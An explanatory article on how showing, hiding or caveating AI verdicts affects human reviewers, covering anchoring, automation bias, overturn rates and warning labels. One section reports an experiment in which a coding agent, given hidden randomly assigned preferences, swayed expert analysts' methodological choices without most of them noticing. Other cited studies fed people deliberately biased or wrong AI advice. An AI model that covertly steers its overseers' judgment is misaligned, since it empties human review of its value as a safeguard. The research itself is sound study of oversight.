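# Hiding an AI verdict from human reviewers or labelling it with a warning: effects on judgment, review time and overturn rates

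## What does a reviewer see, and what is there to protect?

Many organisations have an AI system assess a case, such as a social media post, a medical scan or an insurance claim, before a person decides it. The system's conclusion, or verdict, can be a label, a score or a recommended action. The person who makes or confirms the decision is the reviewer. Whoever builds the review software has to choose how much of the verdict to show, because reviewers who have read it may stop working out their own answer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that US policymakers who rely on human review as a safeguard may get reviewers who don't exercise their own judgment.

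In an invented case, two captains in an amateur football league trade insults on a social network, and one writes to the other: "Show your face on Saturday and you're finished." A classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, labels the post "harassment, 91%". The label is wrong, because the two have swapped lines like this all season and the other captain replied with a laughing face. A reviewer can see that reply by opening the thread, which takes one click.

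This post could reach a human reviewer for two reasons. The first is that its score may be too low for automatic removal. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) describe a system with two thresholds, where software settles the cases that score very high or very low and people review the ambiguous ones in between. If the platform removes posts automatically at 95%, ours falls just short of that threshold. The second reason is quality control. According to *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues, platforms can send reviewers a sample of the posts that a classifier has picked out to measure the classifier's accuracy.

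If the score is well calibrated, about 91 of every 100 posts with that score are harassment. The reviewer has to decide whether this post is one of them.

### The designs, from full display to silent removal

The designs below run roughly from the most exposure to the verdict to the least.

| Design | What appears on the screen | What the reviewer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Full display | The post, a link to the thread, and "harassment, 91%" | The case, plus the AI's conclusion and its confidence |
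| Caveat | The same, with a line such as "AI can be wrong, check the context" | The same, plus a general reminder that gives no clue about this post |
| De-emphasis | "Possible policy issue" in small type, or the label behind a click | The conclusion in a vaguer form, or on request |
| Independent-first review | The post and thread; the label appears once the reviewer has recorded an answer | The case alone for the first answer, everything for the final one |
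| Evidence-only display | The post and the earlier messages that the AI retrieved, with no label | The AI's material without its conclusion |
| Selective removal with a deferral notice | No label on some cases, and the message "The AI has left this case to you" | The case, plus a hint that it is a hard one |
| Silent removal | The post and thread, with no message | The case, plus whatever the reviewer can guess |

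*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) presents an early version of this scale, from full human agency to full automation, for an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Any such order is approximate. In independent-first review, the reviewer eventually sees the whole verdict, so it ranks above de-emphasis only in how well it protects the reviewer's first answer. Selective removal may not affect our post, since a system that withholds its verdict when it is unsure would probably keep a label at 91% confidence and remove one at 55%.

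Evidence can also reveal the verdict. Lai and Tan highlighted the words that weighed most in their classifier's decision, but they hid whether each word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because that would have revealed the label. This is harder in a harassment queue, where highlighting "you're finished" is already close to giving a verdict. Showing evidence without the verdict works better when the evidence could support either conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences. Their evidence-only screen showed search results and verbatim quotations from web pages, and left out the AI's reasoning and rating.

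Telling reviewers that a verdict has been withheld gives them information that removing it without notice does not. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) had people look for animals in wildlife photographs under four conditions: no message, a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both. They suspect that the notice led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Even participants who saw no message knew about the AI from the instructions. Moderators can similarly infer a hidden verdict if every post in their queue was flagged by a classifier. To prevent this, a platform has to mix in unflagged posts.

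### Anchoring, automation bias and reliance

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to be pulled toward a value or answer they have already seen. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen the wheel stop at 65 gave a median estimate of 45%, compared with 25% for those who had seen it stop at 10.

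Participants in that experiment had no reason to think the wheel's number was related to the United Nations. Professionals at their own work can also be swayed by numbers they have little reason to trust. *Anchoring effect*, a chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, recounts a study in which judges considered a sentencing demand from a computer science student who played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months passed sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months for the identical crime. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), legal experts moved towards the demand even when they had thrown the dice that set it. So anchoring can occur without trust in the source, and a moderator who distrusts the harassment classifier may still drift towards its score of 91%. This inference is uncertain, though, because the judges considered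 a number of months and answered in months, while the moderator sees a percentage and has to answer yes or no.

One way to bridge the gap is to imagine that the reviewer holds a rough probability in mind and removes the post if it passes 50%. Researchers on advice-taking measure the shift with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

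Suppose the reviewer would put the chance of harassment at 40% without seeing the AI's score, but settles on 60% after seeing its score of 91%. The reviewer has moved 20 of the 51 points between the two estimates, which gives the AI's score a weight of about 0.39. That is enough to change the decision from "leave it up" to "take it down", even though the reviewer never decided to defer to the AI.

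However, a weight above zero does not prove bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that it is generally sensible to give honest, independent advice about half the weight in a judgment. The wheel and the dice are convincing evidence of bias because, unlike most AI verdicts, they carry no information, so any movement towards them is error.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as over-reliance on automated outputs while "discounting contradictory information". Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the term applies only when the reviewer has realistic access to the contrary evidence. They distinguish a weak form, which resembles negligence, from a strong one. A moderator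 who removes the football post without opening the thread shows the weak form. A moderator who opens the thread, sees the laughing face and removes the post anyway, because the system is usually right, shows the strong form. If the platform had deleted the thread, the same removal would be a mistake but not automation bias. They also would not apply the term to a moderator whose workload left no reasonable time to look. That exception may excuse many real moderators, and it places the blame on whoever set the quota.

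The strong form may not be a bias, since a reviewer who is unsure and follows a system with a good record looks fairly rational. Jovchevski and colleagues respond that the test is whether the trust fits what the system can do, whatever the reviewer's own confidence. I find this most persuasive when the reviewer knows of a specific blind spot. If the moderator knows that the classifier reads single posts and ignores replies, 91% deserves little weight on a post whose meaning depends on the reply.

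Rosbach and colleagues measured both automation bias and anchoring. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They counted a case as automation bias when an expert replaced a correct estimate with the AI's wrong one, which happened about 7% of the time. They measured anchoring as the weight of the AI's estimate in the expert's final estimate, which was nearly as large as the weight of the expert's own first estimate. They treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias, but the courtroom results are a reason to separate the two, because dice can anchor a judgment even though they are not automation and people don't defer to them.

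Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe outcomes, so removing the football post is over-reliance whether the cause was anchoring, misplaced trust or a full queue. Leaving up a real threat that the AI had correctly flagged is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can count.

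The usual definition of over-reliance can include errors that the AI's verdict did not cause. Suppose the reviewer would have misread the football post as a threat without any help. The AI and the final decision were both wrong, so the case counts as over-reliance, although the verdict changed nothing. Some researchers therefore record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice, and look only at cases where the answer differs from the advice. Jain and colleagues instead compare assisted people with unassisted people on the cases the AI gets wrong, and count over-reliance only if the assistance made people do worse.

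### Three aims that can conflict

If "protecting judgment" means getting more correct final decisions, a reviewer's independence has no value of its own, and the reviewer should mostly follow the AI where it is much the better judge. Lai and Tan's classifier spotted fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, in a task where people do about as well as chance. Showing its label raised people's accuracy by about 21% in relative terms. Jain and colleagues later found that an AI could be better overall but worse on the cases where it was least confident. Their AI beat individual raters by 87.7% to 75.1% overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the raters' majority vote.

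It can also mean keeping the reviewer's errors independent of the AI's, since two checkers who make the same mistakes are little better than one. The platform needs this independence when it uses reviewers to grade its classifier, because a reviewer who has read the classifier's answer may simply repeat it.

It can also mean a decision that the reviewer can justify. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings a reviewer owes the affected person reasons drawn from the case itself, and that "the system is usually reliable" does not meet that duty. They accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it clearly outperforms people at something people cannot verify. A single harassment post is not a matter of life and death, but a captain who loses his account over a joke could fairly ask for reasons beyond a percentage.

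Suppose the classifier has flagged 100 posts as harassment and is right about 90 of them. Under full display, a hurried reviewer confirms every flag and makes 90 correct decisions. Under silent removal, the same reviewer reads each thread, clears seven of the ten harmless posts, and wrongly clears 17 of the 90 real ones. That leaves 80 correct decisions, so silent removal did harm by the first aim. But the reviewer and the AI now disagree on 24 posts, and a colleague who rereads only those will see seven of the AI's ten mistakes. Full display produced no disagreements to reread. Under silent removal, the reviewer can also give a reason from the thread for each decision, right or wrong.

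### Counting what reviewers reverse

The overturn rate is the share of AI verdicts that reviewers reverse, here 24 of 100 under silent removal. If the reviewer never saw the verdict, a different answer counts as a reversal. The catch rate is the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers reverse, here seven of ten. The false overturn rate is the share of correct verdicts that reviewers reverse, here 17 of 90. A low catch rate means over-reliance on the AI, and a high false overturn rate means under-reliance. The overturn rate does not separate the two, and it also changes with the AI's error rate.

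Only the overturn rate can be measured without knowing the right answers, and a recent trial of a working review screen shows how little can be concluded without them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied staff who check AI-generated video advertisements for an online catalogue. One version of the screen puts an "Auto-flagged" tag on a question and lists the AI's findings, each of which the reviewer must accept or reject. The other hides the findings but keeps the catalogue photographs and product facts. One reviewer checked the same 60 advertisements both ways, two weeks apart, and marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when the findings were shown and 19% when they were hidden. The findings may have drawn attention to defects that are easy to miss, or the reviewer may have accepted false alarms. On a separate set of scenes, which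 people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, fewer than half of the AI's product flags were right. Agarwaal and colleagues had no such labels for the 60 advertisements, and they say they cannot tell how many of the extra marks are correct.

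## Can reviewers ignore a verdict they have already seen?

To keep its reviewers independent, a platform could leave the verdict on the screen and tell them to make up their own minds. This works only if a moderator who has read "harassment, 91%" on the football post reaches the same answer they would have reached without it. In the earlier example, that answer was a 40% chance of harassment, and the moderator ended up at 60%. To ignore the verdict, they would have to subtract those 20 points, but they never wrote down the 40%, so they can't look it up. They will still remove a joke if they subtract too little, and will start to clear real threats that the classifier had correctly flagged if they subtract too much.

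### How a number gets into a judgment

Tversky and Kahneman attributed their wheel-of-fortune result to insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they are shown, move away from it as they think of reasons to, and stop too early. On this account, the moderator starts at 91%, opens the thread, sees the laughing face, lowers the estimate to 60% and stops there because that seems reasonable. With more effort, the same moderator would have lowered it to 40%.

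Mussweiler, Englich and Strack favour a different explanation, selective recall. To decide whether a number could be right, people consider how it might be right, and this brings to mind facts that fit it. The moderator asks whether the post could be harassment and remembers other posts in which "you're finished" came before a real assault, but less easily recalls the hundreds of times footballers have said it as a joke. Telling the moderator to disregard the 91% does little, because the one-sided memories can remain even after the moderator sets the number aside.

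These explanations suggest different remedies. If reviewers adjust too little from the verdict, more time and a stronger motive to be accurate should help. If they selectively recall facts that support the verdict, they may spend the extra time collecting more of them, and asking them to look for reasons the verdict could be wrong would be better. Both processes could affect the same decision.

AI verdicts can also change a decision in more ordinary ways. The reviewer may treat the verdict as evidence or be convinced by an argument the AI gives. Both experiments below recorded only people's final choices, so they cannot separate these effects from anchoring.

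### Recruiters and a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applicants. Each participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. The researchers used work histories that other people had rated as similar in quality, and signalled race through names and membership of student and community associations.

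Participants did this four times, for different jobs. The first time they had no AI recommendations. After that they saw three sets in random order: one that favoured neither race, one with a moderate bias and one with a severe bias. The researchers set the recommendations themselves instead of using a working AI, and based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs.

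Participants had to choose three people, so their selections were normally majority White or majority non-White. The table gives the results for the better-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations shown | Share of AI recommendations favouring White applicants | Estimated share of participants choosing a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
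| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-White applicants | 0% | 9% |

People chose evenly without a biased recommendation, but reproduced the bias of a moderately biased one almost exactly. Their choices differed clearly from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then about nine in ten participants followed it. They resisted slightly more in the low-paid jobs. When the AI recommended only White applicants, 85% chose a White majority, and when it recommended no White applicants, 14% did.

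The 90% figure applies only to attentive participants making close calls. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's choices, and even a weak influence could decide between them. The AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, and Wilson and colleagues dropped every trial in which a participant chose that applicant, on the grounds that the participant wasn't paying attention. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people would follow a recommendation that was obviously bad.

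The participants who thought poorly of the advice are the closest this experiment has to people trying to ignore it. At the end, participants rated the quality of the recommendations and how important they had been to their decisions. Those who valued the advice tended to make more biased choices. But those who rated it as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White applicants for the better-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White applicants than when they saw no recommendation.

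When a severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, people who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average, so their self-reports seem accurate for those trials. When the bias went against the stereotypes, their choices changed by 49.3%. Each participant saw only one direction of bias, so the two figures come from different people, and Wilson and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. The finding is still a reason to doubt reviewers who say they don't pay attention to the score.

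### Analysts who had already taken a side

Most participants in the hiring experiment had little or no experience of hiring. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested people on work from their own profession. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports their experiment with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. The participants worked with Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code on request. Anthropic makes Claude Code, employs two of the three researchers and published the work.

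The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend whether to expand or end the programme. This required four choices on which textbooks allow more than one answer, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes the agent's hidden instructions, which were to argue honestly for its option, leave the data alone, and change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

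The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had set the agent's preference, so an analyst who ignored it would have matched it about half the time, whatever the analyst's own preferences were. In an ordinary workplace, an expert and an AI might agree more often because both are right. The same 86% would appear if the agent's preference had settled 72 of every 100 choices and the other 28 had split evenly, adding 14 for the agent's option. Herdağdelen and colleagues also put the effect of the agent's preference at 72 percentage points.

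The effect was similar across the four choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives agreement rates of 92% on how to measure productivity, 90% on how to weight the data, 82% on the method of comparison and 81% on which farms to count.

Some analysts had no opinion until the agent raised the question, so adopting its view doesn't show that they failed to ignore it. Cases in which an analyst had already taken a side are better evidence. Mediafax reports that analysts switched in 60% of these cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% serves as a baseline, because people sometimes change their minds without any pressure. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 53 percentage points, close to the 54-point gap between the press figures. Having an opinion first, which the next designs try to arrange, therefore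 did not reliably stop analysts from switching when the agent argued against them.

This is a harder test than a harassment score, because a classifier that outputs "91%" gives no arguments. The researchers made the agent's preferences stronger than normal to measure the effect, and they tested only one task with one model. They preregistered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick points out. The 72-point effect is too large for these limitations to account for, although its size may not carry over to other work.

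### Do people notice?

A reviewer who noticed a verdict's influence might try to correct for it. But more than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and Obozrevatel reports that the agent had swayed them about as much as the others. Many of the analysts seem to have believed of themselves what Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes as the usual assumption about work with AI agents, that the agent does the calculations and the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

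Their written explanations were also a poor guide to the agent's influence. When asked to justify their choices after the task, 77% repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not simply forgotten what happened.

This fits the selective-recall explanation fairly well. Someone who has heard a good case for one option can easily recall it when they need a reason, and finds the case for the other option harder to recall. The result also fits plain persuasion, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the analysts were convinced or just went along. Either way, a manager can't tell from reviewers' written justifications whether they thought independently. A moderator could remove the football post with the note "direct threat naming a time and place", and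 nobody reading it would know whether the score had led the moderator to that conclusion.

People can sometimes tell that they are being influenced. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that adapted its advice to each participant's circumstances changed people's decisions, and those people also reported feeling more influenced. Their average rating was modestly higher, at 5.20 against 4.46 for the comparison group, while their other opinions of the AI barely differed. But a reviewer needs more than some sense of being influenced to correct for it. The moderator who ended up at 60% would have to know both the direction and the size of the shift.

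### Being influenced is different from being wrong

No analyst made a mistake just by agreeing with the agent, because both options were defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues avoid calling their result over-reliance because the term requires a right answer, and their four choices had none. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* goes further and objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. That seems right for a single decision, since nobody would think less of an analyst for accepting the same argument from a colleague.

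The agent may even have prevented errors. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it, and six of them made serious methodological mistakes, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The analysts who worked without it had less experience on average, so the groups are not comparable and the agent may account for little of the difference. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat every sign of AI influence as harmful, since reviewers who were never swayed by AI advice would also lose any benefit from it.

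The case for worrying is stronger across many decisions. In the hiring experiment, any single shortlist was reasonable because all four qualified applicants deserved an interview. But a company that repeated the pattern over thousands of shortlists would be discriminating by race, even if every recruiter's choice was defensible. Similarly, Mediafax notes that several research teams using the same model may reach the same conclusion because they share the model's preferences, and readers will mistake this for independent confirmation.

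The same could happen on a moderation team. Suppose 1,000 posts a month are close calls, and the classifier tends to favour removing sporting insults. Fifty moderators who each give the score a little weight will remove more of these insults than they would without it. The platform will then have a stricter policy on them that nobody decided to adopt, and checking individual decisions won't reveal it, because each one will look acceptable.

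AI influence can make even an individual judgment worse. In July 2026, Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi released five experiments in which a total of 3,132 people answered difficult questions with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong. Participants could always say they didn't know, but according to TecnoAndroid, seeing a suggestion made them much less likely to do so. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence in their answers nearly doubled.

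The researchers also paid people for correct answers and penalised wrong ones, which weakened the effect only slightly. If people were merely stopping their adjustment too early, the financial incentive should have helped more. But the questions were hard, and people who don't know the answer have nothing to adjust towards, even with an incentive to get it right.

### What helps people resist

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) found that more experienced radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions less than beginners did, but still followed some. Later work gives little reason to expect experience to protect reviewers more than this. In the 2025 hiring experiment, people who had hired or managed staff were affected about as much as people who hadn't, and the 2026 analysts were professionals working in their own field. These results don't contradict the mammography finding,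 because experience can help a radiologist see that a suggestion is wrong, but it is less useful when the options are equally good and there is no error to spot.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff who screened calls about child welfare often resisted erroneous scores in their real work. This suggests that people don't always defer to a score they have seen, and it fits with how rarely the pathology experts gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one.

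The most likely explanation is that the call screeners had an account of what was happening to a particular child, and could notice when the score didn't match it. The people in the hiring experiment had five short CVs and four minutes, and couldn't find out anything more about the applicants. They also had no past decisions to learn from, whereas someone who uses the same tool every week may learn where it goes wrong. Field studies and laboratory experiments differ in many other ways, so this is a guess about which difference mattered.

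The analyst experiment offers some support for this. The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, which had a much smaller effect than its preferences on the four earlier choices. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. By that stage, the analysts could check the agent's advice by comparing their estimate of the programme's benefit with a threshold given in the task, a 3–4% rise in productivity. On the earlier choices, they had only the agent's arguments and their own.

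The effect on the final recommendation may not be real. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate it at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069 in their main analysis. If the agent's preference made no difference, chance would produce an effect at least this large in the expected direction about 7% of the time. A simpler analysis, which does not account for differences between participants, gives a p-value of 0.037. With 50 people, the experiment was too small to establish whether the effect is real.

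However, the threshold protected the analysts less than it might seem from these figures, because they compared it with an estimate that depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers predicted each analyst's recommendation using only the options that the agent had been assigned, by coin flip, to favour on those choices. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the most common recommendation. An analyst could apply the threshold correctly and resist the agent's advice about the programme, but still reach the conclusion that the agent's earlier advice had made likely.

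The moderator has a written harassment policy in place of the threshold, and the thread in place of the screener's call. A moderator who opens the thread and finds the laughing face has a specific reason to reject the 91% score, and doesn't need to estimate how far it has shifted their judgment. An instruction to ignore the score doesn't give such a reason to a moderator who sees only the post. The thread is a weaker safeguard if it shows only replies selected by the classifier, because the moderator may then apply the policy faithfully to a selection that already favours removal.

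## How much do cautionary labels help?

The easiest way to get moderators to check the thread under the football post is to print a caveat next to the score. Moderators still see the verdict, which is right for many posts, and the platform doesn't have to redesign its queue. But reviewers can do much more with some caveats than with others.

| Caveat | What the moderator reads | What the moderator can do with it |
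|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can be wrong, check the context", beside every verdict | Check every post a little harder |
| Warning before the task | "One in ten of this system's flags is wrong", once, at the start of a shift | Settle on a general level of trust, and try to remember it |
| Known-bias warning | "This system reads single posts and ignores replies" | Open the thread whenever the meaning could depend on a reply |
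| Case-level uncertainty flag | "Low confidence", on some posts only | Spend more time on those posts and less on the rest |

Only the known-bias warning gives the moderator a reason to open this thread. The standing disclaimer and the warning before the task apply equally to every flagged post, and the classifier is right about most of them. An uncertainty flag, like selective removal, probably wouldn't apply to a post that scored 91%.

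The drawback of a known-bias warning is that someone must first identify the bias correctly. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, cite a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people lost trust in a fair model after reading a warning that it was biased.

### A warning before the task

Vicente and Matute tested warnings on a task from their 2023 paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. Whether a patient had the disease depended only on which colour was in the majority. A label above each picture gave a simulated AI's verdict. In the usual version of the task, the AI classified 50 of the 60 pictures correctly and got the other ten wrong, all of which had the same 40/60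 mixture of colours.

In the 2023 experiments, which had no warnings, people working alone misjudged 6% or 7% of those ten pictures. People who saw the AI's verdicts misjudged between 19% and 37%, depending on the experiment. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it still misjudged 18% of such pictures in one experiment and 33% in another. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) likewise found that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves.

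The 2026 experiments added a warning to this task. Participants read it once, before the AI-assisted pictures began, and then classified 60 pictures with the AI and 25 without it. In an experiment with students, the warning stated either that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct or that 20% were wrong. In two online experiments, all participants read a sentence about how AI recommendations can help to reduce human error. The warned participants then also read that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations".

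The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the 198-person experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| Participants | What they read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 198 people online | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
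| | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 243 people online | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups did better in every comparison, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Among the students, the only reliable difference was between those who read "20% wrong" and those who read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, not after the AI was turned off. A direct comparison between emphasising the AI's errors and emphasising its accuracy showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.997), so it doesn't support Vicente and Matute's conclusion that emphasising errors is better.

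The best evidence that warnings help comes from the 198-person experiment. Warned participants made fewer errors across the whole task (p = 0.005), although the warning explained only about 4% of the variation in errors not explained by other factors. While the AI was on, the warning's benefit was about 13 percentage points in that experiment but only 3 in the 243-person experiment, which used the same wording. The 3-point benefit could easily be chance. Even with the warning, people with the AI made eight times as many of these errors as people without the AI.

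Whether the warning protected people afterwards is harder to judge. Vicente and Matute argue that it did, because in the 243-person experiment unwarned AI users still made significantly more errors than people who had never seen the AI, while warned users did not. But a more direct test compares warned users with unwarned ones, and the difference between their error rates (15% and 24%) was not statistically significant. The difference between warned users and people who had never seen the AI (15% and 6%) may have missed significance only because the groups had about 80 people each. Warned users made fewer errors than unwarned users in all three experiments, which counts in the warning's favour.

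Most people knew that the AI made mistakes, whether or not they had been warned. The students who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time. This was closer to the true rate of 17% than the other two groups' estimates, yet these students followed its mistakes the most. In the 243-person experiment, more than 80% of each AI group said they had noticed errors, but nobody had told them that the errors were all on one mixture of colours. A known-bias warning would have been far more useful here, since people could judge that mixture well once they looked at it, but none of the three experiments included one.

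The bias also spread to unclear cases despite the warnings. After the AI was turned off, participants saw some pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the 198-person experiment, warned participants sided with the AI's earlier bias 59% of the time and unwarned participants 66% of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This may matter more to a moderation team than the result on clear cases, because its reviewers get many of the ambiguous posts.

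### What caveats cost in good advice

The tissue task could hardly have shown any harm from a warning, because people who ignored the AI would still have been right about nearly every picture. A warning is riskier when the reviewer needs the help. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used harder questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Two were logic problems from the admission test for American law schools, and two asked people to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a photographed jar. About 400 people answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. Good and bad advice were equally common.

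A quarter of the participants saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. Another quarter saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third group, the researchers coloured the words that the model had been least likely to produce. The last group got the reasoning without the answer, so they had to do the final calculation for the jars themselves.

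Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the AI's advice differed from the person's first answer. In the table, over-reliance is the share of unhelpful advice that people followed, and under-reliance is the share of helpful advice that they didn't follow. In the jar task, people counted as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway to the AI's number.

| Advice shown | Logic: over-reliance | Logic: under-reliance | Jars: over-reliance | Jars: under-reliance |
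|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| With uncertain words coloured | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Without the answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic problems, the disclaimer made people less likely to reject helpful advice and less likely to follow unhelpful advice. The combined measure is how often people followed helpful advice divided by how often they followed unhelpful advice, where a ratio of 1 means that they can't tell the two apart. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

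That result could well be luck, because it is one p-value of 0.04 among 12 comparisons. The researchers compared this ratio with the plain version's for each of three interventions, once on the logic problems and three times on the jars, where they used three definitions of following the advice. None of the interventions reliably changed the share of correct final answers either. On the jars, people with the disclaimer gave the advice less weight overall, but they were not reliably better at telling good advice from bad.

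Colouring the uncertain words is the closest match in this experiment to a case-level uncertainty flag. On the logic problems, it cut over-reliance by 18 points, a reliable effect, but under-reliance rose by 14 points, which might be chance. If both changes are real, the net benefit depends on how often the AI is right when the reviewer disagrees with it. Suppose a moderator at first disagrees with 100 verdicts, and the AI is right about 70 of them. With colouring, the moderator would accept about five fewer of the AI's mistakes but reject about ten more of its correct verdicts. If the 18-point and 14-point changes hold, colouring reduces total errors only when the AI is wrong in at least 44% of disagreements.

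A different kind of flag might help more. The colours marked words that the model had a low probability of producing, but a word can have a low probability simply because there are several ways to put the same point. The researchers told participants which words were uncertain but not how they had worked this out. Flagging posts that a well-calibrated classifier scores near 50% would give moderators more useful information, although it would still miss the football post.

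Leaving out the answer produced the lowest over-reliance on both tasks, but it also made people reject useful advice more often. If any movement towards the AI's number counts as following it, people who had to finish the jar calculation ignored 33% of helpful advice, while people who saw the answer ignored 9%. Many of them may have thought the calculation wasn't worth doing. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw it in full. The disclaimer added little time.

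People's confidence didn't reliably indicate whether they had used the advice well. On the logic problems, participants across the four groups gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after doing so correctly. Only the disclaimer group gained reliably less confidence after following bad advice than after following good advice. The disclaimer may therefore have made people slightly less confident in their wrong decisions. That could make a moderator more willing to ask a colleague, though participants in the experiment didn't have that option.

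### Does the word "AI" make people careful?

An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers suggests that experts don't look twice at a judgment just because it is marked as the work of an AI, so that label may not be enough without a warning. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, and said that either a colleague or a grading algorithm had given it. The grade was always wrong, as some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2. A checklist marked each of the five parts of the answer as right or wrong, which made the fair grade easy to work out.

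The teachers then gave their own grade. When the original grade was too harsh, theirs was on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.6 points if they thought an algorithm had. When the original was too generous, the averages were 1.9 and 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers report that the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 22% for harsh grades, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%.

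The outcome is a distance, so the result shows that teachers corrected the AI's harsh grades by less, but not whether they corrected them less often. The colleague's grade influenced teachers almost as much. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points off, so on average teachers closed only about half of the gap under either label.

The study's explanation for the difference is hard to accept as it stands. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the algorithm as more competent than a colleague when its grade was harsh. But they also report that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both situations. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

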